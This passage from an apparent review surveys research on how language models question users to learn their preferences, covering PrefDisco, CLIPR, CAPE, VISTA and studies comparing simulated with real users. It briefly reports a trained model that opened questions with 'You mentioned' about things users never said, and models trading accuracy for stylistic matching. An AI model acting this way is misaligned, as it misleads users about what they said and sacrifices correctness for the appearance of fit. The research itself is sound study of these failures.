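In the GATE experiment on stealing bread, Li and colleagues found no sign that the model's questions had shifted participants' views, but models that argue for a moral theory do shift people's views. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o either deontological (rule-based) or utilitarian (outcome-based) principles, then had people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one version or the other.

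In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a large benefit, and in the other ten it brings too little to justify the harm. The researchers used a method called process dissociation to separate two tendencies, which its standard form calculates like this:

U = P(reject | small benefit) − P(reject | large benefit)

D = P(reject | large benefit) / (1 − U)

U is the utilitarian tendency, D is the deontological tendency, and P(reject) is the share of harmful acts the person rejects. Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts with a small benefit and six of the ten with a large benefit has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.6 / 0.7, or 0.86. The two scores show whether someone has become more concerned with consequences, less attached to rules, or both.

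In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a model a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Each model raised the tendency it had argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological tendency and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers from the discussion instead of applying a new principle.

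The second experiment suggests that the effect went beyond those dilemmas. Its 274 American participants also rated 11 policies, such as compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination, which the models had not been set up to discuss. People who talked to the deontological model scored higher on deontological tendency than people who judged the dilemmas without talking to a model. This increase was associated with a lower intention to vote for each of the 11 policies. The utilitarian model had no such indirect effect. Participants rated the policies in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect on their policy views lasts.

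Questions can influence people's moral judgements even when the model asking them, as in GATE, isn't arguing for a theory. "Would it matter if the thief's children were starving?" brings up a consideration the user may not have thought of, and four of the kidney interviewees changed their minds with nobody arguing against them. A model arguing for one theory pushes everyone the same way, while a question may make one person stricter and another more lenient. Li and colleagues compared group averages, which would miss changes that cancel out. Repeating the experiment by Lyu and colleagues with a third model that only asked questions would measure the effect directly.

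### Should a system adopt the user's moral views?

Lyu and colleagues ask whether models should promote particular moral principles or adapt to each user's own. One argument for adapting is that a developer who builds one theory into a popular model could shift many people's views without their noticing. Another is that people weigh the same facts differently for reasons they can defend. A doctor who thinks dependants shouldn't count would have little use for an assistant that counts them. One of the kidney interviewees worried that AI systems "don't think like me".

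Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a model which does only what its user wants can harm other people, because some users mean harm and others are under pressure to compete. The user's view may also be temporary. If a system learned a doctor's priorities in one session and applied them for a year, the doctor's mood that day could affect who gets a kidney. A system that always agrees with users also gives them less reason to reconsider their views.

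The case for adopting any user's views is therefore strongest when the system only helps that person think, for example by pointing out that today's choice conflicts with last week's. It is much weaker when the system decides what happens to someone else. Kidney allocation needs rules that patients and the public can examine, even though combining many people's judgements can leave minority views with little influence. Most of the kidney interviewees wanted AI to have a role between helping people think and deciding for them. Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in these decisions, but 17 wanted people to use it cautiously, and several said a human should always make the final decision.

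## 2025 to 2026: tests on new users, and learning from other people's preferences

Since late 2025, researchers have tested whether language models find out what kind of explanation a new user wants. People who ask a chatbot the same factual question usually want the same answer but may need it explained differently. A medical student who asks about chest pain may want the technical terms, while a frightened patient may want reassurance in plain words, and neither is likely to say so in the question. Researchers have also used records of other people's preferences to predict what a new user hasn't yet told the system.

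### Turning exam questions into interviews

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, built a test of this from existing benchmarks, which are collections of problems with known answers. (The lead author is Shuyue Stella Li, not Belinda Li, who led the work on GATE.) *PrefDisco* appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. The test works like this:

1. Language models invent 100 people, each with an age, a job, hobbies and a personality.
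2. The researchers take 100 problems from each of ten benchmarks, in subjects from competition mathematics to medicine and social situations. They pair each problem with ten of the people, which makes 10,000 pairs.
3. For each pair, a language model decides which features of an explanation matter to this person, such as jargon, analogies or reassurance. It gives each feature a preferred level and an importance.
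4. The model under test receives the problem, with instructions to find out the user's preferences before answering. It has at most five turns.
5. A simulated user answers each question briefly and volunteers nothing.
6. GPT-4.1 grades the final explanation on every feature in the person's profile.

Preferences depend on both the person and the situation, because the same student may want technical terms while revising and plain language in a medical emergency.

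The score for an explanation r is a weighted average of its grades:

PrefAlign(r) = Σ_j w_j · g_j(r, v_j)

Here v_j is the level of feature j that the user prefers, and g_j is a grade of up to 5 for how closely the explanation matches that level. The weights w_j show how much each feature matters and add up to one. Li, Bose and colleagues then rescale the score so that 0 is the same model's score with a generic answer and 100 is its score when it receives the whole profile in advance.

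Suppose a patient gives reassurance a weight of 0.75 and plain language a weight of 0.25:

| Explanation | Grade for reassurance | Grade for plain language | Score | On the 0 to 100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| After a question about language only | 1 | 5 | 2.0 | −67 |
| After a question about reassurance only | 5 | 1 | 4.0 | 67 |
| With the whole profile | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 100 |

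A model that asks only about language may write an explanation that is plain but cold, which suits this patient worse than the generic answer. The score covers only the features in the profile, so adding jokes or historical background that the user doesn't care about doesn't lower it.

### What 21 models did

Li, Bose and colleagues tested 21 models, seven each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on ten tasks. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29.0 per cent), the explanations suited users worse on average when the model could ask questions first than when it simply answered. Each combination's result is an average over conversations, so the share of personalised answers that were worse may differ from 29 per cent.

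The exact share is also uncertain, because six of the 61 results are within one point of zero and an earlier workshop version of *PrefDisco* reported 42.6 per cent for 22 models. The size of the gains is perhaps more informative. All 210 published results average about 7 on the scale from 0 to 100, so the typical model got very little of the benefit that knowing the user would have brought.

One reason is that the models asked few questions, an average of 1.42 or 1.48 (the paper gives both figures), although they could have used five turns. Models that asked more tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.445. However, when the researchers made the models ask a fixed number of questions, up to eight, the extra questions helped with social problems but not with mathematics or science.

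Accuracy also fell. The models solved 65.2 per cent of the problems when they simply answered, 61.8 per cent when they had the whole profile, and 60.1 per cent when they had to ask. Two-thirds of the drop occurred without any conversation, so having to satisfy the preferences seems to lower accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell by 12.1 per cent on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but rose by 5.4 per cent on common-sense questions. Li, Bose and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics teaches models only a few ways to reach an answer, which fail when a beginner needs a different one.

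The instructions may also have contributed. In one published conversation, the final prompt listed matching the user's preferences as the model's primary goal. Asking questions also improved the match with users most on AIME, by about 12 points on average, so some models may have given up correctness for style.

### One florist, 23 preferences

One of the invented users is Le Thi Lan, a 70-year-old floral designer from Hanoi, who needs help with a percentage problem about a school party. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked whether she wanted to go through it step by step, and she said yes. Its second question checked that it had understood the percentages, from which it learned nothing about her. Its explanation scored 2.56, compared with 2.82 when it asked no questions. When given her whole profile, it compared the students to flowers in a bouquet and scored 4.06. Its score after asking questions was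 −21 on the normalised scale.

The case also shows how hard the test is. Li, Bose and colleagues describe the profiles as sparse, but Lan's lists 23 features, and the most important ones each have a weight of only 0.054. If a model asked five perfect questions, and each answer raised one of those features from a grade of 1 to a grade of 5, the score would rise by about 1.1 points, less than the 1.24 points that the whole profile added. A model that stops after one or two questions therefore loses less than the five-turn limit suggests.

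The grades are also noisy. Neither of the first two explanations connected the party to Lan's life. GPT-4.1 gave the generic one a 1 for real-world connection but the other a 3, on the grounds that a party could loosely relate to event planning.

For each of 20 problems, three graduate students judged the relevance of ten features that a language model had marked as relevant and ten that it had marked as irrelevant. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss kappa (a measure that corrects for chance) of 0.463. The paper also reports an accuracy of 61.5 per cent against the majority vote, which its appendix defines as how often the average student agreed with the majority. That can't be right, because at least two of the three students always agree with the majority, so the average can't be below 66.7 per cent. If the figure instead measures how often the language model's labels matched the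 majority vote, they were not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Do newer models ask better questions?

The newest models tested on PrefDisco date from 2025, and no results appear to have been published for the models of late 2026. Other tests suggest that models still ask too little. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone for a user. Some of the details they need are in the user's history, and others are known only to the user. The best agent asked for only 44.3 per cent of the details it could not have found elsewhere. Between 23 and 40 per cent of the questions agents asked were unnecessary. Adding a separate stage for clarifying questions raised both the success rate and the share of unnecessary questions.

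*Beyond expert users* (2026) describes both problems in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In one conversation, the model stopped asking questions because the user said they were flexible about most of the remaining details. It didn't check whether the user had no preferences about those details or hadn't thought about them yet. In another conversation, about films, 14 of the model's 20 questions were about requirements the user had already stated.

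### Letting the model decide that it knows enough

CLIPR, the system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), has the language model decide when to stop asking questions, instead of using a fixed limit of five turns. It is for household assistants and robots that receive requests such as "Bring me a drink" when several drinks would fit the request.

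CLIPR starts with about ten example requests and the possible actions for each, but not the user's choices. The model looks for differences between the actions, such as hot or cold, that the conversation has not yet settled, and asks about them. It stops when it judges that it has enough information or when it reaches a limit, then writes the user's preferences as a numbered list of rules. In one conversation, the user wanted cold drinks, no caffeine after 2 pm, and fruit rather than crisps. The rules included serving all drinks cold and avoiding caffeine after lunch.

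Unlike a GATE transcript, the rules are short enough for the user to check, and a different model can often use them with little loss of accuracy. But writing the rules can lose details. For example, "after 2 pm" became "after lunch", so this user might not get a coffee at 1:30 pm.

CLIPR can also ask again later. The user says whether each decision was right, and if accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, the model may ask another question and propose new rules. The program adopts them only if they do at least as well as the current rules on the decisions made since the last check. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, 25 of 33 proposed changes failed this test.

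In a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, CLIPR and GATE each began with up to five open-ended questions about kitchen preferences:

| Correct choices (%) | CLIPR | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| 14 situations similar to the examples | 84.0 | 69.5 |
| 41 less familiar situations | 87.3 | 85.3 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. CLIPR also had an advantage because it could ask for clarification after making mistakes, while GATE could not. With a simulated user and up to 15 questions, GATE got all 14 familiar situations right, compared with 94.6 per cent for CLIPR. Rules therefore seem most useful when the conversation is short. The experiments did not separately test whether the model correctly judged that it had enough information. Hyk and Saisubramanian also assume that preferences are stable and that users give feedback on every decision.

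Some evidence suggests that models stop asking questions too soon when they can choose when to stop. Pranav M R and colleagues let their trained models choose how many questions to ask about a hidden picture, and compared this with a fixed number set to match the hidden details. With patient simulated users, the model trained on such users asked 1.9 fewer questions than the fixed number, and the model trained on impatient users asked 4.8 fewer. Both missed details that the fixed number of questions would have recovered.

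### Ask, change the limits, or act

As in the tax guide example, a question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the system does. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turned this principle into a test with answers that a program can check.

Suppose a group is choosing a flat, and the system doesn't know whether one member prefers flat B to flat C. If flat A is best for the group either way, the system should recommend A without asking. If the choice between B and C depends on that member's preference, it should ask. If no flat meets the group's budget, asking about preferences won't help, and the system should propose the smallest permitted change to the limits.

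The main test has 4,320 problems about flats, meetings, allocating objects and matching pairs. Half call for action, and the other half call for a question or a change to the limits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6 per cent of the time. It made 303 of its 321 errors on problems that called for action, failing 14 per cent of those problems and less than 1 per cent of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 likewise made 468 of its 551 errors on problems that called for action.

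This looks like the opposite of the PrefDisco result, but the tasks are very different. A PrefDisco user mentions no preferences, so nothing in the conversation draws attention to what is missing. Here, each problem is complete except for one visible gap. The models seem to react to whether a gap is visible, without working out whether it matters.

Li, Lin and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 2,160 of the problems. Specifying exactly what the response should contain raised its accuracy from 92.6 to 94.6 per cent, and also requiring evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, raised it to 97.6 per cent. Once the response requirements were explicit, a reminder about when to intervene made little further difference. Designers of an interviewing system could similarly have the model write, before each question, what it would recommend after each likely answer.

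### CAPE: learning how preferences go together

The systems described so far learn about a new user mainly from that user's own answers. Collaborative filtering also uses other people's ratings, and a similar approach may work for explanations. Someone who wants a lot of detail often wants worked examples too, so one answer can reveal several preferences.

Bose, Li and colleagues, led by the same two researchers as PrefDisco, used this idea in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their method, CAPE, does most of its learning before the new user arrives:

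1. The program studies complete profiles of other users and learns which preferences go together.
2. When a new user arrives, it starts with the probabilities found in that population.
3. It chooses a feature to ask about, such as humour, using either the expected information gain or the uncertainty of the answer.
4. The user replies with a number from 1 (strongly avoid) to 5 (strongly prefer), or has no preference. The program updates its probabilities for all the features.
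5. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile, including features it never asked about. GPT-4.1 then writes an explanation to match.

The update in step 4 uses Bayes' rule. In the easiest version to follow, the program updates the probability that the user belongs to each of several types. If there is no data about other users, a language model could supply the starting probabilities, as one does in Agentic-Priors, by Arcanjo and colleagues.

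### The user who rejects a conversational tone

In an example from Bose and colleagues, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both how much they want a conversational tone. It then asks the user who answered 5 about humour and the user who answered 1 about formal definitions.

Invented numbers can show how the calculation leads there. Suppose there are two equally common types of user, casual and formal. A casual user has a 5 per cent chance of giving a conversational tone a 1, and a formal user has a 45 per cent chance. After a 1, the probability that the user is the formal type rises from 50 to 90 per cent, which changes the other predictions:

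| Chance that the user wants | Casual type | Formal type | Before any answer | After rejecting a conversational tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal definitions | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Humour | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| A structured format | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

At the start, questions about definitions and humour would each provide 0.40 bits of information about the user's type. After the user rejects a conversational tone, the question about definitions would provide 0.16 bits and the one about humour 0.14, so the program asks about definitions. If the user wants definitions, the probability that the user is the formal type rises to 98 per cent. The program can then predict a 79 per cent chance that the user wants a structured format, without asking about it.

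In the published example, the formal user's remaining answers also fit this pattern, and CAPE found all three preferences in each user's profile.

The main results come from a version without types. It predicts the user's preference on each feature using linear regression, which takes a weighted sum of their answers about other features and includes a measure of uncertainty. This version did better than the one with types on every dataset. It has about 12,000 adjustable numbers, while the language models that Bose and colleagues trained or prompted for comparison have 8 billion each.

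### What five questions added

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four of the PrefDisco tasks, with 100 problems per task and 50 simulated users per problem. They removed features that came up in at least 10 per cent of problems, as well as any that fewer than three users cared about. Each user then cared about two to four of 20 to 30 features, and CAPE could ask about the 15 most relevant. They trained on 80 per cent of the problems and tested on the rest.

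The scores are on PrefDisco's scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| CollabLLM, trained to be interactive | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
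| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

CAPE has the highest score on every task, but a system that asks nothing and assumes that every user has the average preferences still scores 75.5 per cent (fourth row). CAPE's five questions add only 4 to 6 points, depending on the task, so a user who finds questions annoying could reasonably prefer to skip them.

Part of the reason may be that PrefDisco's score doesn't penalise unwanted extras. The profiled users may also tend to want more of a feature rather than less. In Lan's original profile, 19 of the 23 features have a preferred level of 4 or 5. If most profiles are like hers, an explanation with a lot of every feature would score well, even though a real reader might find it far too long.

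Bose and colleagues report that reinforcement learning needed 2.5 times as many questions as CAPE to reach the same score in mathematics, seven times as many in medicine, and over 15 times as many in the other two tasks. But in every task except mathematics, the population average with no questions already scored higher than the model trained with reinforcement learning did after five questions. Much of CAPE's efficiency therefore comes from starting with the population average rather than from its questions.

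The choice of question mattered even less. Bose and colleagues compared random selection with four other ways of choosing questions. On the raw scale from 1 to 5, random questions scored only 0.01 below the best method on each task, no more than the usual variation between trials. In mathematics, random questions did slightly better than those with the highest expected information gain. In a separate comparison, choosing questions well reduced the number needed by about one in six. Learning how preferences go together did matter. Without that knowledge, the score improved on the population average only very slowly as the program asked more questions.

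### Why the trained model asked everyone the same questions

The model trained with reinforcement learning was Llama 3.1 8B. Its training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), reinforces conversations with above-average rewards, much as in the 20 Questions experiment by Hartmann and colleagues. The only reward was the score of the final explanation, which came after all five questions.

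This gives the model very little to learn from. There are 360,360 possible sequences of questions about five of the 15 features, but the researchers ran only eight conversations per case. If a user cares about three of the 15, five random questions find one of them on average, and about a quarter of the time they find none. When a conversation gets a good score, the reward doesn't show which question helped, or whether any did. A fixed list that works moderately well for the average user is much easier to learn than a different list for each person.

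In mathematics, the model learned to ask every user the same questions, whatever they answered. In the example about walking to work, it asked both users about tone and then about academic citations. It found one of the casual user's three preferences and none of the formal user's.

In a medical example, the model asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on checks, storytelling and preventing errors. According to their profiles, only one user, an inspector, cared about any of these. A violin maker answered four of the model's five questions by saying he had no strong preference, and the model kept asking questions from its list.

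Bose and colleagues measured how often two users who gave different answers then got different questions. This happened 39 to 62 per cent of the time with CAPE and 0 to 28 per cent with the trained model. But more varied questions are not necessarily better. In mathematics, CollabLLM varied its questions more often than CAPE, mostly between general topics such as the user's background, and scored 26.4 per cent. The trained model scored 76.2 per cent without ever varying its questions.

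Two other versions of the trained model had related problems. One, which had no list of features, opened every conversation by asking how the user would like information presented. The other, which talked to a more cooperative simulated user, learned to begin its questions with "You mentioned", followed by something the user had never mentioned. The simulated user went along with this, so nothing in training discouraged it.

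Reinforcement learning may still be able to produce good questions despite these failures. The curiosity reward avoids part of the problem by scoring every turn. Bose and colleagues similarly suggest keeping CAPE's model of preferences fixed and training a questioner on top of it, with a reward for the information gained at each step. This would also make the comparison fairer, because CAPE learned from a separate label for every preference, while the model trained with reinforcement learning learned from one score per conversation.

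The other comparisons also give CAPE an advantage. The prompted model was also Llama 3.1 8B, which is far weaker than the best models of 2026, and it had no information about what other users prefer. The study didn't include a stronger model with the population's average preferences in its prompt, which would be a better comparison.

### New features and unusual people

Like OPEN, CAPE can ask only about features on a preset list, although its list changes with the problem. Bose and colleagues leave free-form questions and automatic discovery of new features to future work.

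The users were simulated too, and did not always match their profiles. The violin maker gave the highest rating to preventing errors, which was not one of his two listed preferences. The training and test data were also split by problem rather than by person. PrefDisco has only 100 invented people, so if CAPE's 50 users per problem came from that group, most of the users in the test had also been used to create the training data, although the program was not given their identities.

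A system that fills in missing preferences from other people's answers will make most of its mistakes about people who don't fit the usual pattern. Suppose the user who rejected a conversational tone and wanted formal definitions also enjoys jokes. In the invented example, the program would estimate only a 22 per cent chance of this. It would leave out the jokes and would detect the mistake only if it happened to ask about humour. Someone from a small cultural group may have many such unusual combinations of preferences. The average score could rise while the explanations for these people became worse than generic ones.

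Bose and colleagues warn that the learned patterns could carry social biases, and recommend letting users correct what the system infers. They don't report how scores differed between typical and unusual users. They also removed features that fewer than three users cared about, which left the rarest preferences out of the test.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar approach with real people's recorded answers. It used data from the World Values Survey, in which 5,652 people in the United States and Britain had each answered about 130 questions on subjects such as religion, politics and trust. The program learns 32 numbers that summarise a person's values, and asks the question whose answer should reveal most about the person's other answers. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of the information expected from the first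 question. For example, if the first question is expected to reveal 0.2 bits of information and the fraction is a tenth, the program stops when every remaining question is expected to reveal less than 0.02 bits.

On average, this rule stopped after about eight questions, or 6 per cent of the questionnaire, and kept 94 per cent of the improvement that came from using all of a person's answers. The standard adaptive tests in the comparison kept at most 42 per cent. The program looked up answers that people had already given, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to its questions in a conversation.

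Xu and colleagues also checked cases where a person disagreed with the majority, which a system that always predicts the most common answer gets wrong. Across majority and minority answers combined, VISTA had the largest net gain of the methods they compared, while giving a language model all of a person's answers in the prompt produced a net loss. Using population data therefore doesn't have to push every prediction towards the majority, at least for people in two countries whose views resemble those of enough other respondents for the program to learn from.

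## 2026: what happens when real people answer

Most researchers who have built questioning systems since 2024 have tested them partly or entirely on simulated users. Simulated users cost little, don't drop out and can complete thousands of conversations overnight. But the results apply to people only if people would answer in much the same way. In 2026, several groups checked this by giving the same tasks to people and to language models.

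Li and colleagues had already run a small check of this kind for GATE, in which GPT-4 answered the questions as a series of invented people. For articles, each persona was a short biography, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons and learns languages. For stealing bread, it was a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics of duty. For email, it was a formal pattern that addresses had to match. The simulated conversations lasted up to five turns.

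In the article and email tasks, the methods that did better with personas generally also did better with people, but not in the bread task. Li and colleagues suggest that a single persona prompt may not capture the subtleties of moral reasoning. A persona that always follows Kant is also more consistent than real people, who often change their answers to difficult moral questions.

Even the match on email is weak evidence. The researchers compared methods turn by turn. A written prompt has no turns, so this left little more than the three types of GATE query to compare, and three methods would fall in the right order by luck one time in six. The check also tested which method works best on average, not whether a persona answers as a particular person would.

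### Customers who are too easy to serve

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people with simulators on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. Each of the 451 participants received a customer's goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and played that customer in a chat with the agent, GPT-5.2. Three people did each of the 165 tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

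The simulated customers were wordier and more polite, as GPT-4o's figures show:

| Share of the customer's messages (%) | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Uncertain | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Changing approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

To score each habit, the researchers used a measure of overlap:

Dice = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the model's figure, H is the human figure, and a score of 100 is a perfect match. For politeness, GPT-4o would score 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. Zhou and colleagues combined such scores with measures of whether the agent succeeded as often with the simulator as with people, and whether the simulator rated the agent as people did. On the resulting index, separate groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably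 more lifelike.

Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while people waited for the agent to ask. Having these details upfront made the agent's job easier. It succeeded on up to 77.8 per cent of tasks with simulators, but on 63.6 per cent with people. GPT-5.1 also rated the conversations too generously. Its average rating of how human the agent seemed was higher than people's by 55 per cent of the scale.

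Better instructions may not be enough to fix this. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. The prompt brought some habits closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

If a recommender's simulated users are more forthcoming than real people, an open-ended question will seem to yield more than it would from a person. Simulated users can also reveal too little. PrefDisco's volunteer nothing, whereas people in the GATE experiment sometimes added reasons to a yes-or-no answer. The size of the gap between simulated and real users may also be different for questions about taste, because Zhou and colleagues' participants were playing assigned customers rather than describing their own wishes.

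### Right on average, wrong about the person

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries contributed to PRISM, a public dataset for which they described what they wanted from AI and rated responses from 21 language models. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited them back for *PRISM-X* (2026), and 530 took part. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model. Another had further training on everyone's earlier ratings, and a third had the same kind of training plus a small set of learned numbers for each individual. The fourth received a written description of the person in its prompt.

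The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographic details, values and description of what they want from AI. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In another, it held the conversations itself.

| Compared with the participant's own ranking | Same favourite (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25 | 0 |
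| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1 | 0.22 |
| The participant's own ratings of the same conversations | 68.8 | 0.57 |

When averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the human ones across the four models, although one version swapped the top two. But GPT-4o usually picked the wrong favourite for a particular person. The average could be enough for a developer who wants to know which model is most popular, but developers question a new user to find out how that user differs from the average.

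The last row also shows that people are not perfectly predictable. In nearly a third of cases, the conversation they rated highest was not the one they ranked first. A predictor that scores 70 per cent on such a task may therefore be close to the limit.

In Kirk and colleagues' study, people also rated the model trained on everyone's preferences 4.3 points above the ordinary one on a 100-point scale. Personalising it with the individual numbers added only another 1.5 points. In CAPE's tests with simulated users, the population average likewise accounted for most of the improvement.

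The model with a written description of the user in its prompt scored 3.6 points below the ordinary model, largely because its answers were shorter. The descriptions came from profiles and earlier conversations, so this doesn't test a questioner's transcript. But it shows that a system can have information about a user and still give answers the user likes less.

### People edit less than a model does

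Simulations can also mislead researchers about which methods work. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) studied two ways of learning from a user's edits how they want articles summarised. One puts the user's last five edits into the prompt as examples. The other keeps a written list of preferences and updates it after each edit.

GPT-4o first simulated users who each edited 20 summaries for an audience such as young children or chief executives. After a single edit, both methods produced summaries that needed less editing than those from a system that learned nothing, but the methods improved little after that.

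When real people each edited ten summaries, only the list method led to significantly less editing by the end. The groups had only 8 to 13 people, so this doesn't show that the list method is better. Everyone in the list group also mostly just cut sentences, which Gröner and Chiou took as a possible sign of fatigue.

People's edits were very different from GPT-4o's. Summaries for children averaged 88 tokens (words or parts of words) after people edited them and 157 after GPT-4o did. The list method correctly recorded that one user had shortened the text a lot, but not the lengths before and after, so the later summaries were no shorter.

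Of the 76 people recruited, 64 finished, and the main analysis used 30. The researchers removed 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who made no changes to the first summary. Some of those 16 may have thought the summary was good enough, and a real system would need that information. The conclusions were much the same with less strict exclusions.

### Practising with the wrong partner

An inaccurate simulator may do more harm in training than in testing, because the assistant adapts to it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same small assistant and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to act as a user, much like STaR-GATE's Roleplayer. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots. In both cases, language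 models judged the conversations and supplied the reward.

The researchers then had 283 people compare the assistants. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained one only 51 per cent of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58 per cent of the time, and to the other trained assistant 57 per cent of the time.

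Giving the role-player a personality, such as impatience, and a real opening message produced an assistant that did better on a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, but not as well as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger model as the role-player made little difference, while a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 68 to 75 per cent. The benchmark conversations came from the same collection as the fine-tuned simulator's training data, which may have given that simulator an advantage.

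The fine-tuned simulator helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. This raises concern about training on preferences, where the right answer depends on the user, as it does in creative writing.

However, these results don't mean that fine-tuned simulators are always more lifelike. Suh and colleagues based theirs on an existing method called UserLM, but a UserLM model scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, partly because it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It seems a simulator can be bad at playing an assigned customer and still provide useful practice for open conversation. Training with role-players can also succeed. CollabLLM and the picture-describing model of Pranav M R and colleagues both did better with real people than their untrained versions did.

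### Which findings are most exposed

Some findings about questioning, including estimates of how many questions a system needs, come only from simulated users. CAPE, for example, asked simulated users five questions, and they answered every one from a profile. Real people may skip a question, misread it or have no view yet. CAPE's small lead over asking nothing could disappear if their answers were even slightly less reliable.

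The training results for STaR-GATE and the curiosity reward are also open to doubt, because language models played the users and, in most of the tests, judged the results. Simulated results about moral views need particular caution, because GATE's personas failed on that topic. GATE's advantage on articles and OPEN's better use of people's choices are more reliable, because real people answered the questions and then made the choices that the systems had to predict.

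### Two choices or a written prompt

Even real answers may not match what the same person later chooses. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared people's descriptions of their preferences with their choices. The 267 participants first chose between two lotteries 13 times, where each lottery was a set of possible payments with their probabilities. With those choices still on the screen, they then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices, and the researchers tested how well Claude Opus 4.5 could predict these.

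| What Claude received | New choices predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65 |
| Two choices between easy lotteries | 68 |
| The person's written prompt | 71 |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73 |
| All 13 choices | 74 |

The difference between 71 and 74 per cent is statistically significant but amounts to only 0.4 of a choice per person. The more practical finding is that two informative choices could predict as well as the written prompt. Easy choices, where one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher average payment, were not enough. This agrees with the theory behind expected information gain, because nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way.

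Prompts were least useful for people whose choices didn't follow the standard theory of risk. For example, someone may prefer a guaranteed payment to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger payment to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the standard theory predicts that the person will prefer the same payment in both. The researchers looked for up to four such reversals per person. Each reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points with prompts and 2.6 with choices. A person may follow this pattern consistently without being able to describe it.

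People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants, prompts worked better for 28 per cent, and the two methods tied for the rest. When participants had to pick one method for the agent to use, 56 per cent of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the method they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. Prompt writers in the GATE experiment had similarly overestimated how much they had covered.

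A system that has both a user's prompt and a record of their choices must also select which to follow. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. Changing the model could therefore change how much a user's own words affect the result.

### What a direct comparison would need

Ellis and Huang tested prompts that people wrote without help, so their results don't show that choices are better than answers to a model's questions. The prompts Claude wrote were about as useful as the choices, so a written prompt can contain the necessary information. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, while people's averaged 239. Good questions might help people supply what they left out, but people may be unable to describe some preferences, however well a model asks.

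The GATE experiment found the opposite for articles, where open-ended answers were more useful than labels. The difference in subject probably explains much of this. Lotteries differ only in amounts and probabilities, so one choice is relevant to many others, unlike a verdict on one article.

A direct comparison would randomly assign people to write a prompt, answer a model's open-ended questions, make a fixed set of choices, or make choices that a program selects for their expected information gain. Everyone would have the same time, and the same model would make all the predictions. The experiment should include a subject like lotteries and one like articles.

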